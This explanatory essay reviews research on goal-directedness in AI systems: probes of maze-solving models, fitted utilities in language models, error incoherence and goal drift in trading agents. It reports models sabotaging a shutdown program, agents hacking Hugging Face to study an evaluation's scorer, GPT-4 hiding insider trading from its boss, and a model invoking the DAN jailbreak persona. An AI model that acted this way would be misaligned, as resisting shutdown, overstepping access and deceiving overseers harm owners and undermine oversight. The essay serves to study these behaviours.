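The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the destination in every run. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Three quarters of its inefficient moves went towards the key. Another test had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model collected that key in 67.3% of runs, and reached the destination slightly less often than when there was no key.

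Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This would hardly show in performance scores, because the model still reached its destination 98.9% of the time in the grids with a useless key and no door.

To find out what the model represented, researchers trained a probe to predict what was in each square from the model's activity. The probe was correct about 70% of the time. It usually placed the model and the destination within two squares of their true positions, but was much less reliable about walls.

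The researchers also used this rough map to judge the model's mistakes. A move that is wrong on the real grid may be right on the decoded map, and on average 57.9% of the wrong moves were. The model might then be pursuing the right goal with an inaccurate map. But its moves agreed with the best route on the real grid about 87% of the time, and with the best route on the decoded map only 82.5% of the time, so the probe misses some of the model's information about the grid. The decoded maps explained more moves when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the destination, but this also makes it easier for any move to count as correct.

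Another probe, used to look for plans, correctly predicted the model's next move 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards. Before the reasoning, it also got five moves in a row right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guesses. Random guessing is easy to beat, though, because someone walking down a corridor usually keeps going the same way. The rough map became harder to read after the reasoning, perhaps because it was no longer useful once the model had chosen a move.

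The evidence is weakest on cause and effect. The researchers replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the model or the destination was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it answers. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes had decoded the map had no effect. This is weaker evidence than the best experiments on the Sokoban network, in which researchers changed a plan and the network followed the new one.

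### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score reflects how well a formal model fits a system, not a property the system has by itself. They test this idea on the familiar example of the mouse.

If the mouse is in a maze with no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. Every possible behaviour scores zero on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest possible score here, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. This objection is less damaging if one treats the score as evidence, because a zero then means that the observer has learned nothing either way. For example, a man who searches his house for keys that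 he dropped in the street has a goal, but an observer who only records whether he gets nearer to the keys will find no sign of it.

Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. An experimenter can separate some of these possibilities by replacing the cheese with bread or by feeding the mouse first. But she can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and she can't test them all. A measured goal is therefore always approximate. This matters little when predicting what a mouse will do in a familiar maze, but more when an AI system meets a situation that nobody tested.

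Rajcic and Søgaard then put two mice in the maze, each able to smell the cheese and see the other move. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the first mouse may be relying on that uncertainty. MacDermott and colleagues' measure assumes that nothing else in the maze reasons about the mouse. Game theory has methods for such cases, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This is a serious practical problem for AI agents that work alongside people and other agents.

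They argue that looking inside the system doesn't help, because different systems can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, though they admit that a better classifier might have succeeded. The experiment is also weak evidence against studying one network's activity while it works, as in the maze and Sokoban experiments, because that method doesn't depend on a goal looking the same in every network.

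The general conclusion seems too strong. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but two people who use the same frame will measure the same speed. Similarly, observers who agree on the choices, the outcomes and the utility function will calculate the same score for a mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that observers have to agree on these first, and that a different choice can change the answer. For example, in Kenton and colleagues' analysis, a learning system with a policy and a critic is two agents if the modeller includes the critic's predictions, and one agent if she leaves them out. Rajcic and Søgaard don't reject the measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use them in suitable settings.

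### Predicting what a system will do next

People often want to know a system's goal so that they can predict what it will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) examine how well past behaviour supports such predictions. They assume that a world model guides the agent, and derive bounds on how it will behave in environments where it has not been observed. These bounds are a theoretical limit on what anyone can predict from behavioural data alone.

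Watching a system's behaviour is not always enough to tell whether it is goal-directed. Suppose a delivery robot always takes the long way round to avoid a bridge. It may believe that the bridge is weak, or it may have learned to keep off bridges. Both explanations fit every trip so far, but only the first predicts that the robot will start crossing once engineers have strengthened the bridge and told it so. More trips past the old bridge won't help an observer decide between them, so she needs to change the robot's situation or look inside the robot.

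### Choosing a measure

The four measures can disagree about the same animal, such as the mouse that gets its cheese every day by making two memorised turns.

| Measure | What the observer needs | Result for this mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | A record of behaviour, and lists of possible mechanisms and goals | Roughly even, because two rules predict the turns about as well as a desire for cheese |
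| Kenton and colleagues | The power to change what the mouse's moves do | An agent if it learns new turns after the change, otherwise not |
| MacDermott and colleagues | A utility function and the probability of each choice | The highest possible score |
| Everitt and colleagues | Separate tests of the mouse's abilities | A full score, if it does as well as its abilities allow |

None of these results shows whether the mouse represents the cheese, which still takes a test such as outcome devaluation.

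The measures are still useful for narrower questions. A company can use Everitt and colleagues' score to check whether a new model does its best on long tasks, provided it can test the parts of each task separately. An engineer can use Kenton and colleagues' method to check whether a system's design would give it a reason to manipulate people before it is built. MacDermott and colleagues' score is suited to testing a specific suspicion, such as that a recommendation system is pushing its users towards certain views. The comparison between agents and devices is the hardest to apply to a large AI system, because the observer would have to list the mechanisms that might explain its behaviour. It works best for small systems, where a simple rule might explain what looks like a purpose.

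## Whether language models pursue goals: preferences, drift and errors

Everitt and colleagues supplied the goal when they measured how fully language models use their abilities. A model might also have preferences that nobody gave it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences by making 23 language models choose between possible events. They used 500 events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". In each question, they described two of these events, asked the model which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B".

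A model can answer the same question differently on different attempts, and it may favour whichever option comes first. The researchers therefore asked each question repeatedly, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each event. They asked about only some pairs, because 500 events make 124,750 possible pairs.

### Fitting a utility function to choices

Mazeika and colleagues assumed that each event has a utility that varies around an average. In their formula, the probability that a model chooses x over y is

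$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

Here μ is an event's average utility, σ² measures how much that utility varies, and Φ turns d into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(2) is about 98%. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until the formula's predictions match the model's actual choices as closely as possible.

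Suppose a model chooses a parrot over a free lunch 84% of the time, and a free lunch over a cold 84% of the time. If σ² is 0.5 for all three, their average utilities could be 2 for the parrot, 1 for the lunch and 0 for the cold. The formula then predicts that the model will choose the parrot over the cold 98% of the time. The researchers can check this against answers they left out of the fit. If the model often chooses the cold over the parrot, no set of utilities will fit its choices well.

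The fit was better for larger models. The largest had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of the groups of three events that the researchers sampled. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

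Mazeika and colleagues also looked for signs that models value some events as means to others. Suppose one situation leads to a good result 70% of the time and another leads to it 20% of the time. If the good result is worth 10 and the alternative 0, the two situations should be worth 7 and 2. Larger models' utilities fit this pattern more closely, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities.

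Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) later tested new sets of options and confirmed that more capable models have more coherent preferences.

These utilities are attributed goals, so they don't refute Sutton's claim that language models lack the kind of goals he had in mind. The objection that any behaviour fits some utility function doesn't apply here, because a thousand numbers summarise choices between more than a hundred thousand pairs and also predict new choices. Simple classifiers could recover the utilities from the larger models' internal activity, but Luo and colleagues found that a model can represent a value without acting on it.

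Making a model answer "A" or "B" also prevents it from expressing a lack of preference, such as Thornley's woman has between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, suggest that a model without a preference between two countries may be swayed by what it associates with their names. They cite an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2025), who added a neutral option to such questions and found that GPT-4o chose it every time. Even coherent choices don't show that a model cares about the outcomes. A program that always chose the country whose name came first in the alphabet would have perfectly coherent preferences without caring about anyone's life.

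A model that picks A over B should pick an improved version of A over B. Graham and colleagues also mention a finding by Ajayi and colleagues (2026) that models at every level of capability often fail to do this, which is hard to reconcile with stable values.

### Offering a model what it prefers

People often work harder for something they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do too. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The options were government policies, or saving a certain number of people of a particular religion or nationality, or animals of a particular species. The utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fit.

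Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese into English. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won a competition. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged each pair of texts without knowing which outcome went with which text.

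Zhou and Ackerman used the same procedure to compare other changes to the prompt. The table leaves out ties.

| Prompt | Compared with | Wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model prefers | An outcome it ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| A plea to make an effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
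| A harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

A plea for effort also made the essays about 17 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome added a third of a word.

The plea improved the models' work, so they were evidently not already doing their best. A bigger difference in utility between the two outcomes didn't improve it, and the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize. On the essay task, the result was the same when the models could reason before writing.

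The interval allows for a small effect, with a preferred outcome winning up to about 54% of the time. A bigger difficulty is that a preference might not show in the quality of someone's work. A professional translator may translate no better when the fee goes to a charity she loves, because she keeps to the same standard for every client, but she would name that charity if asked where to send the money. Companies train models to do good work for whoever asks, which could have a similar effect. The plea doesn't rule this out, because it signals that the user wants a higher standard than usual. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional.

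However, the models wrote worse when the sponsor would fund a harmful cause. They may have cared about the consequences. But Zhou and Ackerman deliberately picked causes that companies had probably trained models to avoid, so the mention of such a cause may have triggered poorer work, as a familiar cue triggers a habit.

The experiment is good evidence that the models weren't writing to bring about the sponsor's outcome, since how much they valued that outcome made no reliable difference. It is weaker evidence about situations where the model's choice directly causes the outcome. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

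How researchers measure a model's preferences also matters. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences estimated from choices with uncertain outcomes describe a model's later actions much better than its stated preferences do. But in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), preferences measured in isolated choices only partly predicted what models did in games where the outcome also depended on other players.

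### Do mistakes point in one direction?

If a model were pursuing a goal that its makers didn't intend, one might expect its mistakes to lean the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by asking models the same question many times, usually at least thirty. They divided the error into *bias*, which is how far the average answer is from the target, and *variance*, which is how much the answers scatter around their own average:

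$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error that comes from variance, rather than bias, *error-incoherence*. Suppose the target is 10 and the error is the average squared distance from it. If a model answers 8, 8, 8 and 8, every answer is 2 too low, so the error of 4 is all bias and the error-incoherence is 0. If it answers 6, 14, 6 and 14, the average is exactly 10, so the error of 16 is all variance and the error-incoherence is 1. With answers of 6, 10, 6 and 10, the bias squared and the variance are both 4, so the error-incoherence is one half. For multiple-choice questions, where answers are not numbers, they used a version of the same split based on probabilities.

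Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on scientific questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same question that used more reasoning than usual with those that used less. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but variance made up a clearly larger share of their error. Raising the limit on reasoning slightly reduced this share for most models, and averaging several answers reduced it more.

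The effect of a model's size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned to head for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

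Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AIs' failures at complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for training that rewards the wrong thing, because a capable model would then pursue it consistently and most of its remaining error would be bias.

Graham and colleagues object to how the study compares models of different sizes. A model that answers a question nine times and is right eight times has an error-incoherence of 1, the maximum. One that gives the same wrong answer eight times and is right once has an error-incoherence of only 0.125. These scores follow from the definition, because the measure describes only a model's errors. But as models improve, their usual answer is right more often, so the share of their error that comes from variance can rise even while they change their answers less.

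They then measured the same data in four other ways, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures of inconsistency fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of three families. This result seriously weakens the claim that larger models are less coherent. It weakens the finding about long reasoning less, because the two groups of answers compared in that case had similar accuracy.

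Even a perfect measure of inconsistency on test questions might reveal little about a model's goals. A model that answers 6, 14, 6 and 14 may be trying to reach 10 and doing it badly, while one that always gives the same wrong answer to a history question probably has a false belief rather than a secret aim. Pursuing a goal can also require varied behaviour, as it does for William James's trapped frog. To detect an unwanted goal, researchers would have to check whether different actions keep leading to the same result.

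The models in the study are also no longer among the strongest. Graham and colleagues ran a different test on newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They wrote 175 short questions that are hard to misread and have either high stakes or an obvious good answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each question twenty times and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. The 16 ordinary models they tested took an average of only 1.06 positions per question. But the experiment used single questions, and most of the models answered with reasoning switched off, so it doesn't test whether errors become more scattered over long tasks.

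### Drifting away from an assigned goal

An agent working on a long task may also start with one goal and end up serving another. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agent's standing instructions gave it one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. As it traded shares over 30 simulated quarters, it received news of rivals' success and emails from unhappy stakeholders, which favoured the other goal but included no instruction to switch.

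Their drift score compares this with a run without pressure. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into shares that suit its goal when there is no pressure, and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. All four models drifted from both goals, but more from profit. When the instructions called the goal the agent's "one and only goal", the models drifted much less.

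This drift may not be a fault. A human fund manager whose stakeholders kept writing to complain might reasonably conclude that the instructions were out of date. The effect of stronger wording supports this reading, because such wording removes doubt about what the employer wants. Similar doubt may explain why models in a well-known experiment sabotaged a program that was going to shut them down before they had finished a task. Graham and colleagues recount that the resistance largely disappeared when other researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task.

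Another of Arike and colleagues' experiments is harder to explain this way. They told agents to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to cutting emissions and sell the shares of heavy polluters. The longer the agents had pursued profit, the more they tended to carry on as before. The researchers found signs that models increasingly repeat patterns in the text as it gets longer. The agents' persistence resembles that of Adams's rats, which kept pressing the lever after long training, but the agents' weights never changed. Their repetition came from the record of their own actions.

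The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. All four models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how much current agents drift.

### Devaluing what an agent works for

Researchers could test whether such repetition is a habit by making its outcome worthless, as psychologists do with rats. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) proposed such a test in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* but did not run it. They are interested in compulsive behaviour in people, which may come from overly strong habits or from weak goal-directed control.

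In one experimental design, a language-model agent earns reward for giving certain responses to certain cues. One copy trains briefly, and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenter then either sets the reward to zero in a separate phase, without announcing it, or tells the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The agent gets no feedback during the final test, as in the experiments with rats.

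If excess habit is the cause, only the long-trained copy should keep responding, and it should still correctly identify which response produces which outcome. If goal-directed control is weak, both copies should keep responding, and both should be worse at identifying the outcomes. Schulz and Scheuber would also block the part of the network that links cues directly to responses, which should make a habitual agent sensitive to the outcome again. This test works only if researchers can separate that part from the rest of the network.

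Schulz and Scheuber think blocking the link would be the most informative step, because language models were trained on text about habits. A model might keep responding after long training simply because that text describes people who do so. To check for this, they suggest asking models from other companies to predict the result beforehand. They tried this on an earlier study, in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events and lower again after a relaxation exercise. Three models from other companies predicted both changes, including their size. So the scores can't show whether GPT-4 was in a state like anxiety or was continuing the text as a human author would.

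This matters a lot for psychiatry, but less for deciding whether an agent's behaviour is goal-directed, because an agent that reliably stops when the outcome becomes worthless passes the test wherever it learned to do so.

A simpler version would also work on agents that companies already sell. Suppose an office agent is compiling addresses for a mailing and reads, in a message about something else, that the company has cancelled the mailing. Nobody tells the agent to stop. Like the woman outside the canteen, it can hold back only by connecting two things it learned separately. An agent that kept collecting addresses would be following an instruction without regard to its purpose.

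### Whose goal is it?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning. It concluded in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

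Even if that is right, the goal could have come from several places. It may have come from the instruction, if the agents were trying to understand the scorer in order to do well on the test they had been set, though the people who wrote the instruction would not have approved of the means. Or training may have rewarded high scores so often that the agents had learned to look for the scorer whatever the task. A model may also behave this way because it is playing a character, such as a relentless hacker from fiction.

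Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued for this last kind of explanation in *Role play with large language models* (2023). On their view, a chatbot that seems to want to survive is playing a character who wants to survive, and need not have that wish itself. They also warned that a chatbot playing such a character can still do harm if it can send emails or spend money. The break-in at Hugging Face is an example of the harm agents can do even if they are only playing a role.

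A character played by a language model may claim to have made a choice it never made. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes asking a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10, reply only "DONE", and reveal the number several questions later. Experimenters can remove all randomness until the last answer, so that every run is identical up to that point. If the model then says 7 in one run and 3 in another, it can't have settled on either number beforehand.

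Shkolnikov applies similar caution to an experiment in which GPT-4 played an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and hid this from its boss. The prompt supplied the role, the pressure to perform and the tip, though it didn't tell GPT-4 to lie. He argues that giving a character an objective in a prompt doesn't make that objective the model's own. To find out whether a model lies *because* lying is advantageous, he compares two false statements: denying a trade that took place and confessing to one that didn't. Only the denial protects the profit. In his own experiments on two families of models, some behaviour looked deceptive but wasn't caused by the advantage of deceiving. In other cases, what the other party knew did affect whether the model favoured a misleading answer.

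But his standard for calling a goal the model's own is very demanding, because it seems to exclude anything that came from the prompt or training. People also get many of their goals from parents, teachers and employers. A doctor may have taken up medicine because her mother urged her to, but she still has the goal of curing her patients. It seems more useful to ask whether a goal stays the same when the instructions and the character change.

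Some models trained to behave badly do poorly by that standard. Graham and colleagues tested a model that others had trained on harmless-looking facts which together match Adolf Hitler's biography. Earlier researchers had described it as taking on Hitler's persona, since it often gave his name when asked who it was. But it was just as likely to name Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?" Another model, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of itself in twenty answers to "Who are you?" Models this inconsistent are poor evidence that training produces a stable character with bad aims, let alone a goal that outlasts the character. Mixing ordinary data into the training restored consistency in another pair of models, so the inconsistency may come from very narrow training.

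Researchers can also test whether a character explains a model's behaviour by examining its written reasoning and internal features. Schulz and Scheuber describe a reasoning model that was rewarded for giving wrong advice. Its written reasoning began to include more mentions of DAN, a persona that users invented to make chatbots break their rules. If researchers remove the internal feature that represents such a persona and the bad advice stops, the persona was probably responsible.

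For most agents now in use, their instructions seem to best explain what they pursue. Researchers have found planning inside some networks, so a model may well represent the goal it has been given. There is much less evidence that models have lasting goals that they bring to every task. The preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found are the best candidate, but they didn't make models work harder.

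The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a harder case, because nobody had asked them to study the scorer. An experimenter could repeat the evaluation in a sealed environment and tell the agents that nobody will score their work. If they stopped studying the scorer, they had probably been doing so to do well on the test. If they still looked for it, training may have given them a habit of seeking out scorers, or a goal of understanding them. To tell a habit from a goal, the experimenter could block the agents' usual way of finding the scorer and see whether they tried another way.
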